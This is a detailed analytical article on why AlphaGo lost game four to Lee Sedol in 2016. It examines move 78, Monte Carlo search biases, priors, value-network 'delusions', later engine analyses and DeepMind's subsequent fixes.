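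Smith blamed random noise. In a lost position almost every rollout is a loss, so the rollouts say little about which move is better. He gave the example of an estimate of 0.05 with an error of 0.03. For a winning chance $p$ estimated from $n$ independent rollouts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 0.03 for $p = 0.05$ and $n = 53$. After 10,000 rollouts it is only 0.002. Noise of this kind can mislead the search about moves it has hardly examined, but it is a weak explanation for the move AlphaGo actually plays, which is the one with the most visits. Kierulf's error is a bias, and extra rollouts from the same careless formula do not average it away.

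### Other explanations for the poor moves

David Ormerod of Go Game Guru considered moves 87 to 101 typical of the mistakes that Monte Carlo programs make. Researchers had described related faults before AlphaGo existed. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013), listed several simultaneous fights among the well-known weaknesses of such programs, including the "two safe groups" problem. Suppose White has two groups that are each safe if White answers correctly. If the simulated White saves each group 80% of the time, both survive in only 64% of the simulations, and Black's program sees a good chance of killing something that can't be killed. (These percentages are invented too.)

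In game four, several adjacent groups on the right side of the board were short of liberties, so misjudged fights may have contributed to moves 87 and 93. They are a less likely explanation for C4, which was in a different corner. Ormerod's comparison also does not explain why AlphaGo, with its much better networks, would still have had the old fault. Part of the answer is that half of each evaluation in the published design came from a rollout. Kierulf thought the value network would recognise a wasted threat as a loss, but the program had no rule that let the network's evaluation override the simulations.

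A copy of AlphaGo would very probably have found Q8 or C5, because it would have run its own search before replying. Opponents ignore such threats mainly in the rollouts. This counts against another suggestion, that AlphaGo's moves would have been right against a copy of itself because it had learned from self-play and had no model of Lee.

Moves 175 and 177 are even harder to defend in this way, since wasting ko threats gains nothing against an opponent who answers them. A player who hopes the opponent will overlook a threat can usually wait and play it later. Kierulf's account does predict this waste, because ko threats gain so much when ignored that a few careless replies in the simulations inflate their estimated value more than that of other moves.

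A third possibility is that AlphaGo was misjudging the game after missing something important, and that its search could not correct this. This fits move 87 fairly well. The value network's estimate had just dropped, and much of the earlier analysis rested on judgments that had turned out to be wrong. But AlphaGo searched again at every turn, and it played well from move 131 to move 141. Confusion left over from the centre fight would not explain why it then made an empty threat on the left edge at move 161. AlphaGo was behind when it played each of the poor moves, but that can't be the whole cause, since it was also behind when it played well. It may have played well then because those positions still offered sound moves that gained something substantial.

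### Remedies and their costs

Go programmers already had a way to make a losing program play sensibly. The program adjusts the komi internally until its estimated chance of winning recovers. If Black is five points behind with a komi of 7.5, the program can calculate as if the komi were 1.5, which puts Black one point ahead. It then chooses solid moves that protect this imaginary lead. In the real game it stays a few points behind, close enough to win if the opponent makes a mistake. SmartGo uses this method, and Kierulf says it also helps in handicap games.

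The drawback is that the program is solving a slightly different game. It may protect a lead it doesn't have and pass up a gamble that offered its only real chance of winning. If the opponent makes no mistakes, the program loses by a small margin.

Kierulf also thought that the method would not work well for AlphaGo. A rollout ends with a full board, which the program can score with any komi. The value network gives no score to adjust, so if the komi were changed in the rollouts, the two parts of the evaluation would use different komi. DeepMind would have had to train a network that took the komi as an input or predicted the score.

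Smith proposed the second of these, a network that predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. He argued that training on 361 results per position instead of one would make it learn 361 times faster, which is too generous because neighbouring points usually belong to the same player, so their results are far from independent. But the score does distinguish between moves when nearly all of them lose. A wasted threat that loses one point lowers the predicted score by one point, even if the estimated chance of winning barely changes.

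Using the score also has a drawback, because only winning counts. A program that only maximised points would choose a certain loss by half a point over a risky move that wins one time in five and otherwise loses by thirty. When ahead, it might risk the game for a bigger margin. Smith therefore wanted the program to use the score only when the differences in winning chance were about as small as the noise. The programmer still has to decide how much a point is worth relative to a small change in winning chance. KataGo, an open-source program first released in 2019, estimates both the score and the chance of winning.

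Kierulf also proposed changing how the search treats an obvious threat. He argued that the opponent either answers or doesn't, so the program should assume the best reply, a rule called minimax, instead of averaging over all replies. In the example this immediately lowers the threat from 12.5% to 5%. But minimax relies on a single estimate for each reply, and when the estimates are noisy it tends to pick the one with the largest error. Averaging protects against such errors, so a program that used minimax only for threats would also need a reliable way to recognise a threat.

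## Why AlphaGo failed: the explanations of March to June 2016

Shortly after the match, Google published a post that gave Lee's move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same figure it gave for move 37, AlphaGo's surprising move in game two. The figure helps explain why AlphaGo did not predict the wedge at move 78, but it does much less to explain why AlphaGo answered with K10. People still often cite it as the reason AlphaGo lost. In June, Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, offered other explanations in a few lines on a conference slide. DeepMind supported them with very little data.

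### What the 1-in-10,000 figure measures

The figure is the prior of move 78, the policy network's estimate of how likely a strong human player was to choose it. David Silver describes the same kind of estimate for move 37 in a 2017 documentary about the match. He looked inside AlphaGo after that move and found that it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it, according to Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, an automatic and rather faulty transcript of the film.

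Google's post gave the probability of move 37 being played "by a human" but left out those words for move 78. DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* now omits them for both moves and calls move 78 "just as unlikely and inventive" as move 37. Without those words, a reader could easily mistake the figure for the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, or for a measure of the move's quality.

In the forum discussion where apetresc had summarised the game, one user recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that the chance of someone playing move 78 was less than 1 in 10,000. In a scene after the game in the film, someone reads out a more exact figure of 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, and someone then concludes that only one in ten thousand humans would have found the move.

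That conclusion misreads the figure. DeepMind trained the policy network on the moves people played, so a player who sees a move and rejects it counts the same as one who never sees it. The players were also mostly strong amateurs. The figure does not measure how many professionals would have found the wedge in Lee's situation, with the centre closed and no ordinary move that would have saved the game.

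The rating was still remarkably low. About 280 points on the board were empty, so a random choice among them would have picked L11 about 0.36% of the time. The network gave the wedge about one-fiftieth of that probability. When Silver and colleagues published a figure of the policy network's output for a position from one of the Fan Hui games, they left out every move below 0.1%. A figure with the same cutoff would have omitted the wedge.

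There is less reason to trust the exact figure of 1 in 10,000. Silver and colleagues reported how often the network's first choice matched the human move, but not whether moves it rated at 1 in 10,000 occurred about that often. A network can predict common moves well and still be off by a large factor on very rare ones.

### From a low prior to a neglected move

The prior matters because the search uses it to divide its visits. Suppose White has two possible replies to AlphaGo's move 77, and both have shown equal results so far. The search then keeps their exploration bonuses about equal, which means

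$$\frac{P_1}{1+N_1} = \frac{P_2}{1+N_2}$$

where $P$ is a move's prior and $N$ its number of visits. If the popular reply has a prior of 0.3 and 10,000 visits, a wedge with a prior of 0.0001 gets

$$N = \frac{0.0001}{0.3} \times 10{,}001 - 1 \approx 2.3$$

or about two visits. With the film's 0.007% it gets one. The published program needed more than 40 before it compared the replies to a move. It also ran the value network only once on each position, so after two visits its opinion of the wedge would have rested on one value-network output and two rollouts. It would not have compared any of Black's answers.

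The 10,000 visits are only an example, and the real number may have been much higher. AlphaGo kept searching while Lee was thinking, and in the film a commentator remarks, shortly before the wedge, that Lee has spent seven or eight minutes on the move. Silver and colleagues gave a speed of about 1,000 rollouts per second per processor thread on an empty board. At that speed, the 1,202 processors of the October version could run at most about a million rollouts a second, though the real figure was probably well below this because one machine had to manage the whole tree. If the popular reply had 10 million visits, a wedge with equal results would have had about 3,300, easily enough to analyse it properly.

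The assumption of equal results is therefore the important one. Suppose instead that the wedge looked slightly worse for White, by a gap $\Delta$ on the scale from −1 to +1. The search then visits it only as long as its bonus makes up for the gap, so

$$N \approx \frac{c\,P\,\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{\Delta} - 1$$

With the published $c$ of 5, a gap of 0.1 (five percentage points of winning chance) and 10 million visits to the position, the wedge gets about 15 visits. A move that looks equally poor but has a prior of 0.3 gets about 47,000. The position would need 67 million visits before the wedge got 40. A low prior, which is a small obstacle for a move that looks good at once, is therefore a very large one for a move that looks a little bad at first.

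These calculations use settings from the Fan Hui match, and one of them, the softmax temperature of 0.67, is ambiguous. By the usual definition, it raises each of the policy network's probabilities to the power 1/0.67, making unlikely moves even less likely. The ratio of 3,000 to 1 between the popular reply and the wedge becomes about 155,000 to 1, and in the first example the wedge gets no visits except perhaps an initial try. But Silver and colleagues write the temperature as a superscript, which could also mean an exponent. If their program raised the probabilities to the power 0.67, the ratio shrinks to about 210 to 1, and the wedge gets about 46 visits, just past the threshold. DeepMind also did not say whether it had read the 1 in 10,000 before or after this rescaling.

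The arithmetic makes it plausible that AlphaGo had hardly searched the wedge. Only the visit counts from the game could confirm this, and DeepMind did not include them with the figure.

### Move 37 had the same prior

AlphaGo gave move 37 in game two about the same prior probability as move 78, but it still found and played move 37. A low prior alone evidently does not prevent the search from considering a move.

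In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that move 37 must have had a very high action value (the average result of the visits to a move) to overcome such a low prior. By the published formula, its advantage need not have been large. If a million visits to a position are split equally between move 37 and a rival with a prior of 0.3, the rival's bonus is 5 × 0.3 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 0.003, and move 37's is almost zero. Move 37 then keeps its equal share of the visits if its average result is better by 0.003, or 0.15 percentage points of winning chance. With a bigger advantage, it gets most of the visits and AlphaGo plays it.

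But the advantage has to appear early. When the search has visited a position 10,000 times, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.05. After a few visits to the move, that bonus is mostly gone, and the move's estimated value has to be high enough for the search to keep choosing it.

Move 37 probably scored well on first evaluation. Fan Hui says in the film that it made all of AlphaGo's earlier stones work together, and a value network can detect that kind of advantage in a single evaluation. Move 78, the wedge, looked easy to capture and only worked if White followed it up precisely with moves such as M10 and K12. A first evaluation, or a couple of rollouts, would probably have scored it badly. In the film scene that mentions the 0.007% prior, someone adds that "the value's really low", but this may just refer to the prior again.

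This is a guess about evaluations that DeepMind did not publish, but it accounts for the different outcomes and keeps the low prior as part of the explanation. A low estimate for the wedge may even have been correct. Several commentators believed that Black had a good answer to it. If so, neglecting the move did AlphaGo no harm as long as it found that answer once Lee played the wedge.

### Once the wedge was on the board

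The prior probability AlphaGo had assigned to Lee's wedge no longer mattered at move 79, because the search started from a position where he had already played it. All of the search's visits went to Black's replies and the moves that followed.

The priors of those answers mattered, but they were probably not tiny for L10 or L12. Both moves put the wedge in atari, and the policy network's input included liberty counts, so it did not have to calculate that the stone was short of liberties. DeepMind did not publish the prior for L10, K10 or any other answer.

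A forum user suggested a more indirect effect of the low prior. AlphaGo began its turn with almost no stored analysis of the wedge and took only its usual minute or so to reply, so it may have searched the position less deeply than it normally would.

That must have weakened its play somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the mistake. If Lee thought for eight minutes and the search spent all of that time on the move he then played, AlphaGo would have had nine minutes of analysis instead of one. The large version of October 2015 had more than twenty times the hardware of the single-machine version and won 77% of the games between them. A ninefold difference in search is a real handicap, but the single-machine version still plays very well in most positions. An average over whole games could hide a few positions where the extra search is decisive, so this comparison doesn't rule out the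 explanation.

The forum user yoyoma had a better objection, and thought more time at move 79 was very unlikely to have helped because Hassabis reported that the value network's estimate did not fall until around move 87. AlphaGo ran new searches at moves 81, 83 and 85, with the wedge still on the board. If it had only needed a few more minutes of analysis, its estimate should have fallen during those turns.

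Chance might also have played a part. AlphaGo's search is partly random because it samples the moves in its rollouts and randomly rotates or mirrors the board each time it runs a network. Another user, belikewater, thought AlphaGo would probably repeat the whole game, including the mistake, if Lee played the same moves again. DeepMind could easily have checked this by running the Seoul version a hundred times from the position after move 78. Bad luck would be ruled out if AlphaGo chose K10 in almost every run, but there would be much less to explain if it chose L10 in half of them.

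### Huang's two suggestions

Huang spoke on 29 June 2016 at the Computers and Games conference in Leiden. Leiden University's short report on the lecture, *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016), covers AlphaGo's training but not game four. In the forum discussion *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, the user wineandgolover pointed to the part of the lecture about move 79, and yoyoma posted notes from the video.

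According to these notes, Huang's slide gave two explanations, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, with the answer "too deep in the tree". The other was a weakness of the value network, which may have been trained on "too few similar positions". Huang ended the slide by reporting that the latest version no longer had the problem. He had worked on the search and was one of the *Nature* paper's two lead authors, so he was as well placed as anyone to judge, but he presented both explanations only as possibilities.

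#### Too deep in the tree

The term "horizon effect" comes from older chess programs that searched a fixed number of moves ahead and could not detect a loss even one move beyond that limit. Such programs also tended to play pointless threats, because each threat and its answer used up two moves of the search and pushed the loss back beyond the limit.

AlphaGo's search had no fixed depth limit. In the film, a DeepMind team member says it typically looked more than 50 moves ahead, and often more than 60. During game four, someone in the control room asks whether it had searched 95 moves ahead "at the point where we made a mistake". If it had, and if he meant move 79, AlphaGo was following some line almost to the end of the game while missing a problem that appeared in the value network's output about eight moves later.

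"Too deep" must then mean that the search visited the right line too rarely. Suppose that the correct White moves each get 10% of the visits to their positions, and the correct Black moves 50%. After four moves by each side, the line has a share of

$$0.1^4 \times 0.5^4 \approx \frac{1}{160{,}000}$$

Out of 10 million visits, about 60 reach the end of the line. The percentages behind this estimate are invented, but the share shrinks in this way whenever a line depends on several moves that the search does not favour. The search can correct itself once White's moves begin to show good results, but it will do so slowly if those results appear only at the end of the line.

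With the same numbers, visits to the line's last position increase twentyfold after each pair of moves in the actual game, reaching about 25,000 by move 83. If a horizon effect were the only cause, the whole search's estimate should therefore have fallen gradually, and probably before move 87. Nobody outside DeepMind can check this, because Hassabis gave the value network's output, not the search's.

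It is not even certain which output he meant. AlphaGo stored the value network's results and the rollouts' results separately for every move in the tree, and Silver and colleagues show how the network's direct judgment of a position can differ from its average over all the positions the search has looked at. The depth of the search would have affected the 70% only if that figure was the average.

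#### Too few similar positions

If the value network misjudged positions like those after the wedge, the search could visit them thousands of times and still produce the wrong answer. Such positions are off-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the network was trained on.

There may have been few of those examples because of how DeepMind generated them. For the October version, the network trained to imitate human players made the first moves of every training game, and it would have played a wedge like Lee's in about one out of 10,000 such positions. The single random move in each game would have landed on the right point about once in 280 tries. So the policy network's low rating for the wedge may also have hurt AlphaGo by keeping similar positions out of the value network's training.

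The random move must have produced some strange wedges among the 30 million examples. But if the self-play network then missed White's follow-up, the value network learned that such wedges fail.

The Seoul version's training games used the full search, so their results should have been more accurate, but a program whose search neglects a kind of move will rarely play it in training games either. DeepMind did not say how many positions like this one the training set contained, or how it would measure similarity between two positions. Huang's explanation is plausible, but for anyone outside the company it adds little to the fact that the network got this position wrong.

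The team knew about such weaknesses before the match. Fan Hui, whom DeepMind had hired as an adviser, says in the film that he found a big one by playing against AlphaGo all day. Another speaker describes "tricky lumps of knowledge" that the program understood very poorly, where it could be completely delusional, treating living stones as dead or dead stones as living. DeepMind calls such a persistent misjudgment a delusion. The team tried to remove the delusions but ran out of time, and went to Seoul expecting that one might occur.

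Game four fits this description well, because AlphaGo's lead depended on the centre staying closed around Lee's invading stones, and the stones escaped. The film's account makes a faulty evaluation more credible than Huang's slide does alone, since people at DeepMind described the fault before the loss. However, it is a retrospective account in a documentary, and it does not identify the positions Fan Hui had found.

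#### Why both could be true

Huang's suggestions work better together than as alternatives, because either an accurate value network or a deep enough search could have made up for a weakness in the other. At move 79, apparently the value network evaluated the wedge inaccurately and the search did not reach the later positions where the trouble was obvious.

The rollouts were no help with precise sequences. According to yoyoma's notes, Huang corrected an accuracy figure in the *Nature* paper from 24% to 30%, which seems to be the rate at which the rollout formula matched human moves. If the formula also found each correct move in a fight 30% of the time, it would find four in a row in less than 1% of rollouts, so Black would win nearly all the simulations of a fight in which White needs four exact moves.

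A longer explanation attributed to Huang is that the policy network failed to guide the search to the right continuation after move 78. This is reasonable, because the policy network also assigns the priors at every later position. If it gave low priors to the key moves after L10 or K10, the search would have neglected the lines it needed. But the explanation usually includes the claim that the value network had not rated move 78 as likely. This confuses the value network with the policy network, which is the one that predicts moves, and makes it hard to tell what Huang himself said.

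### Search traps

David Ormerod of Go Game Guru offered a similar explanation soon after the game. A tree search saves effort by neglecting lines that seem irrelevant, and he suggested that AlphaGo had neglected some that mattered. Researchers had been studying that kind of failure for several years.

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman examined UCT, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search whose exploration bonus depends on visit counts alone. They found that shallow traps, positions where a natural-looking move lets the opponent force a win within a few moves, occur surprisingly often in chess, even in games between grandmasters. UCT failed to identify these traps and spent much of its time on continuations far deeper than necessary. A minimax search avoids this problem because it checks every reply down to a certain depth.

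The reason is the same averaging that Kierulf blamed for AlphaGo's empty threats. UCT corrects the average once it has visited the refutation often enough, but that can take a very long time if the refutation needs several exact moves in a row.

UCT had been very successful in Go but much less so in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman noted in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that nobody understood the reasons well. Shallow traps offered part of an answer, since the 2010 paper had found them to be unlikely in Go. Ramanujan and Selman also compared UCT and minimax on mancala, a family of games in which players move seeds between pits. In *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, they described it as the first domain they knew of where both played quite well without much adaptation.

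K10 looked good against most White replies and bad against a few exact ones, which is the feature that makes traps hard for UCT. But game four is not a clear example of a shallow trap, because K10 did not lose the game by force within a few moves, and the commentators did not put Lee ahead until move 92. In Go a player can lose a local fight and still have half the board left to play for, which is one reason to expect fewer traps there than in chess.

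AlphaGo's priors sent most visits to plausible moves, so it would find a refutation sooner than UCT if the refutation consisted of natural moves, but later if it included a move with a very low prior. It is impossible to say which applied here without the priors for Lee's moves 80 to 86.

The forum users argued about a cruder version of the same question. RobertJasiek claimed that AlphaGo lost because it did not "read", which in Go means working out a sequence in advance. He did not count Monte Carlo search as reading because it samples some lines and leaves gaps, and he thought DeepMind's team was too focused on neural networks. Uberdude replied that people also leave gaps, so by this standard they don't read either. Uberdude was right about the definition, but Jasiek's complaint about gaps is close to what Ramanujan and colleagues had found in chess.

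Complete reading would have been a difficult remedy. Ten candidate moves at each turn produce 100 million possible eight-move sequences, and a program must still evaluate who is ahead at the end of each. Minimax programs use alpha-beta pruning to skip many of these sequences, but Silver and colleagues noted that it had not been effective in Go. Complete reading would also have relied on AlphaGo's value network for the evaluations. It might have found the problem at move 79, since the network's evaluation did reflect it by move 87, but the program would have played much worse in the rest of the game.

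### Predictions for moves 78, 79 and 87

The explanations differ most clearly in what each would lead one to expect at the three moves.

| Explanation | Move 78 | Move 79 | Move 87 | What DeepMind made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prior for the wedge | AlphaGo does not predict it | Little stored analysis, but no particular mistake | Nothing | The prior, but no visit counts |
| Too little stored analysis | Nothing | A weaker answer than usual, with recovery in the next few turns | Nothing | The general design of the search |
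| Answer too deep in the tree | The wedge looks weaker than it is | A wrong answer with a high estimate | The estimate falls as the line gets shorter | A line on Huang's slide |
| Value network unfamiliar with such positions | The wedge looks weaker than it is | A wrong answer, even after longer thought | The estimate falls when the result becomes plain on the board | A line on Huang's slide and the estimate of around 70% |
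| Policy network neglects the key moves | AlphaGo does not predict it | The right continuation gets few visits | Nothing definite | No priors except that of move 78 |
| Averaging over many replies | Little, unless White's follow-ups are rare choices | K10 looks better than it is | Easily answered threats look attractive | Nothing specific to game four |

Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed around 70% and fell at about move 87. This fits the horizon effect, the weak value network, or both, but not a mere shortage of stored analysis. DeepMind could have tested the first two explanations by having the Seoul version search the position after move 78 for several hours. If the search eventually turned away from K10, the answer had been too deep to find in a minute, but if it stayed with K10, the evaluation was at fault.

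None of this explains why AlphaGo played Q9 at move 87 instead of capturing the wedge. Its estimate had already fallen to reflect the trouble, and a better-informed search should have chosen better moves. AlphaGo's moves from 87 to 101 resemble the way old chess programs played threats to push a loss beyond the reach of their search. But that explanation requires the search to still be missing the loss, which seems less likely after a sharp fall in the estimate than before it.

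In the film, after several of the strange moves, someone in the control room says AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning is "like 45%", and shortly before the resignation someone gives it as 18.2%. The film's editors may have reordered these remarks. If the 45% does belong to this stretch of the game, AlphaGo was making easily answered threats while its estimate was still close to even. Warren Smith's explanation, that random noise hides the differences between moves when nearly every simulation is a loss, would then not apply to these early mistakes.

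Kierulf's explanation, that averaging overrates such threats, would still work, but only if more of the simulated replies were careless. Suppose a sound move wins 45% of the time, and a threat wins 90% if White ignores it and 40% if White answers. The threat scores higher once White ignores it in more than 10% of the simulations. With the invented numbers for a program far behind, 4% was enough.

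After Huang's talk, someone asked how many more holes there were in AlphaGo's network like the one in game four. The summary yoyoma posted includes the question but not the answer.

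## Was move 78 sound? Analyses from 2016 to today

Lee's wedge probably did not work. Gu Li called it a divine move on the day, but within two days several professionals had concluded that AlphaGo, playing Black, would have stayed ahead by answering at L10. Later computer analysis of the position also favoured Black.

A move is sound if it achieves its aim against the best reply. Lee played the wedge at move 78 to free his stones inside AlphaGo's central area, or at least make them live there. Go involves no luck, so a winning position stays winning until the leader makes a mistake. If AlphaGo had been winning and no reply could have stopped Lee, it must have made its mistake before move 78. Kirby, a user in the forum discussion that apetresc started, made this point to people who were disappointed that the wedge had an answer. As long as AlphaGo had been winning, whether the move was sound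 depends on whether AlphaGo lost its winning position before or after move 78.

### The first verdicts

Gu's praise puzzled forum users who had watched Kim Myungwan's commentary, in which Kim could not make the wedge work. One of them, Uberdude, doubted that a player of Gu's level would call a move divine if it failed against the best reply. A rumour then spread that Gu and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, had both found variations that were good for Lee. Another user, Solomon, checked the recordings of their broadcasts. Both men had discussed the wedge, but neither had yet looked at L10, the critical reply. The Korean broadcast had not covered it either.

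Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5 dan professional, looked for an answer to Black's reply at L10 in a video analysis after the game and found none. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9 dan, wrote on Facebook that the wedge did not work even though it combined several of Black's weaknesses. Redmond, who had changed his mind about the move overnight, went over the game again with DeepMind's researchers at breakfast on Monday. According to Garlock, the move's many variations still fascinated Redmond.

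Zhang's and Cho's opinions come from forum users' summaries. An Younggil's is easier to check, because he posted a sequence of moves under Go Game Guru's commentary, and Solomon copied the sequence into the discussion.

### Black's answer at L10

Black plays L10 at move 79, which puts the wedge in atari and connects to the black stone at L9. White leaves the wedge in atari and plays J11 at move 80, two points above his stone at J9. Black has to block at J10, because a white stone there would connect the two white stones and open the barrier. White then plays G11, which puts the black stones at F11 and F12 in atari, and Black saves them with F10. At move 84 White plays K12, which puts K11 in atari as well.

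Black leaves K11 to its fate and plays G10. The asterisk marks this stone, move 85 in An's line.

```
      F G H J K L M N O
16    W . B W . . . B B
15    . W B . . . . B W
14    W B . . . . B W W
13    W B . . W . . B W
12    B W . . W . B B W
11    B W . W B W B W B
10    B * B B . B . W B
 9    B . . W . B . W .
```

An considered G10 essential, though it looks slow, because it guards against a cut at H14. The black stones at G13 and G14 separate Lee's invading stones from his stones at F13 and F14 on the left. If White captures those two black stones, the invading stones escape.

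If White cuts at H14 immediately, putting G13 and G14 in atari, Black extends to H13. This leaves the cutting stone with one liberty, so White protects it with J14. Black then plays H11, leaving the white stones at G11 and G12 with a single liberty at H12. If White extends there, the resulting chain of three still has only one liberty, at J12, and Black plays there to capture it, so the cut fails. Without Black's stone at G10, White's chain would have had a second liberty there, and White would have captured the black stones first.

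The user gamesorry, a 3 dan amateur, posted several variations in which White broke out after L10, one of them through a ko. In one, Black made the obvious move, capturing the wedge at L12, and lost the fight around H14. After watching a video Solomon had posted, gamesorry added that he had overlooked G10 and that White still faced a hard battle. Apetresc had wondered whether White could get anything better than a ko, which Lee would probably lose because Black had so many ko threats around N8.

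In An's continuation, White gives up on the immediate cut and plays K10 to capture K11. Black plays K9 to stop K10 from connecting to J9. White then plays M10, Black L15, White J8 and Black L7. White has captured a stone, but his centre group still lacks a safe connection, and Black's stone at L15 takes up space where the group would make eyes. Kim reached the same kind of position on the American Go Association's broadcast and decided that it was not good enough for White.

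White can also cut at H14 immediately after L10, a line Kirby had found on another website. Black answers at H13, White J14, Black H12, and the barrier holds, but the cut has isolated Black's stones at the top. This lets White reduce the top by about 10 points while keeping the initiative, then gain roughly 15 on the right side. According to the website, White's game would be somewhat difficult but close enough to continue. Kirby preferred this line to An's, which he thought looked bad for White.

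So L10 would probably have kept AlphaGo ahead without deciding the game. It may not have been the only good reply. During the broadcast, one 4 kyu amateur, far below professional level, thought Black could play K12 and answer White's L10 with L12, which holds the barrier one row higher. The stronger players in the discussion focused on L10.

If L10 kept AlphaGo ahead, the program's estimate of about a 70% chance of winning may have been about right after the wedge, while L10 was still available. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) took the figure to mean that AlphaGo had overestimated its chances, which is true of the position after a losing reply. Hassabis said only that the value network's output was around 70% "at move 79", which could refer to the position before or after AlphaGo's reply. If he meant before, that would mean the network's estimate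 was sound and the search chose the wrong move, but if he meant after, the figure would point to an error in the network.

### Later programs on the same position

The open-source program KataGo is much stronger than any human player. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, but it learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, and it uses no rollouts. Its network also takes komi as an input and predicts the owner of each point, so it has roughly the features that Kierulf and Smith wanted in 2016.

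AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a site that sells KataGo analysis, reported that KataGo would "keep a comfortable lead" as Black after the wedge. The two-sentence review does not give KataGo's reply at move 79, its estimated chance of winning or how much it searched, so it supports the professionals' general conclusion but not L10 in particular.

A strong program's evaluation of a position is good evidence of who is winning, but not proof, and nobody has a database of perfect play for full-board Go to check it against. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, cites a case from awari, a game in the mancala family, where researchers did have such a database. They used it to check the two top programs, which people had assumed to be almost perfect, and found that they played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

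Around the beginning of 2018, an amateur gave the position after move 77 to Leela Zero, an open-source program that also learned from self-play. He used a fairly small version of its network. Leela Zero put Black's chance of winning at over 80%, and in about five million cycles of search it never proposed the wedge for White. When he played the wedge himself, it chose the same replies for Black as AlphaGo had, starting with K10, even after a million cycles.

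Leela Zero first chose a different move from AlphaGo's at move 83, playing L14 instead of N8. It then played both sides from that position, with two million cycles a move, and Black won.

Leela Zero chose K10 without having trained on human games, which is evidence against blaming the mistake entirely on AlphaGo's human training games. Black's win also suggests that K10 alone may not have lost the game. However, this was a single game, and Leela Zero, which had missed L10 for Black, also chose White's moves and may have missed White's best follow-up. The commentators in 2016 found nothing wrong with moves 83 and 85, so if AlphaGo was still winning after K10, it is unclear where it lost the lead.

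Judging the players and commentators by these later analyses is unfair. KataGo did not exist in 2016, and they had minutes to assess a position in which the obvious capture at L12 is a trap for Black. A professional could find L10, as Kim did during the game, though An missed it.

### DeepMind's description of the loss

DeepMind later published a commentary on the match by Fan Hui, with analysis by the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Fan, who had access to AlphaGo's data, describes the program as having been confused in game four. He makes the remark in *Game 5* because a moment in the last game looked like a repeat. AlphaGo, playing White, exchanged its move 58 for Lee's 59, and a white group on the left died. Many live commentators had already found a better continuation for White, and Fan asks whether AlphaGo had made "another critical blunder".

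He concluded that it had not, because AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. This is weak evidence by itself. In game four the value network's output did not drop sharply until well after the mistake, so a steady estimate just after a strange move could mean either that the move was a harmless sacrifice or that the program has not yet detected a mistake. The rest of the game is more convincing. By move 68 the dead stones had helped AlphaGo make a large gain at the bottom, and its estimate had passed 70%. The estimate rose to 84% by move 90 and 92% by move 144, and Lee resigned after move 280.

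### Why Lee played it

Lee called the wedge the only move but never claimed that it was sound. It could have been better than his alternatives even if L10 was a good answer, since a player who is losing has no move that wins against perfect play.

Lee also thought Black was AlphaGo's weaker colour, but he did not treat his win as dependent on it playing Black. He asked to take Black himself in game five. According to Fan, Lee had already won with White and wanted to show that he could win with Black too, even though AlphaGo favoured White.

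In March 2026, ten years after the match, Lee returned to the same hotel in Seoul for an event organised by Enhans, a Korean AI company. He used spoken instructions to have its software build a playable Go program, which he said seemed stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. In The Korea Herald's report, he discusses how fast the technology has changed and the personality in human moves, but not why he chose move 78. A column in Kyunghyang Shinmun that week still called move 78 the "divine move", long after professionals had found an answer to it.

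The name is defensible as praise for a practical choice. When every move loses to the right reply, the best move is the one whose right reply is hardest to find, and L11 was excellent by that measure.

It is therefore more accurate to say that Lee won because AlphaGo misread the position than that he found a move it could not have answered.

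## 2016 to 2017: how DeepMind repaired the fault

By late June 2016, about three and a half months after game four, DeepMind had a version of AlphaGo that answered move 78 correctly. Aja Huang reported this in his Leiden lecture, according to notes posted by yoyoma. The notes don't include the new reply, but a correct one would keep Black's advantage, as L10 probably does.

Yoyoma had the impression that DeepMind had mostly trained AlphaGo more. When someone asked whether human games had too much influence on its openings, Huang said that the team had not yet trained a network without human games. DeepMind therefore fixed this position in a version that still started from them.

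Huang's report of a correct move in one position is consistent with either a narrow fix or a general improvement. DeepMind could have added that position and others close to it to the training data until the program chose the right reply, which would have done little to prevent similar misjudgments elsewhere. Or it could have made AlphaGo less likely to misjudge positions in general, including ones nobody had noticed.

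### Delusions

DeepMind had been working on the general problem since before the match. In October 2017, David Silver and his colleague Julian Schrittwieser answered questions on Reddit. When a reader asked about the most difficult obstacle in AlphaGo's design, Silver named the delusions that the team had noticed before the match.

Silver said in a 2020 interview (*David Silver*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that AlphaGo developed a delusion in about one game in five, and that it lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far below human level during a delusion and far above any human level otherwise. Just before the match, the team members held up fingers to show how many games they expected to win, and Silver held up four.

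His forecast follows from the rate. If each game had an independent 20% chance of a delusion, and AlphaGo lost every game in which it had one, the most likely result was a 4–1 win for AlphaGo, at 41%. The chance of a 5–0 win was 33%, and the chance of AlphaGo losing the match was about 6%. Silver did not say which games the rate came from. If he took it from games between copies of AlphaGo, the rate could be too low, because a copy with the same misjudgment might never expose it.

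He counts game four as a delusion, though it doesn't fully fit his description. The value network's output fell about eight moves after AlphaGo's mistake, so the visible misjudgment did not last for tens of moves. The misjudgment may have started before the wedge, if AlphaGo had already overrated the safety of its central area, but DeepMind published no estimates that would show this.

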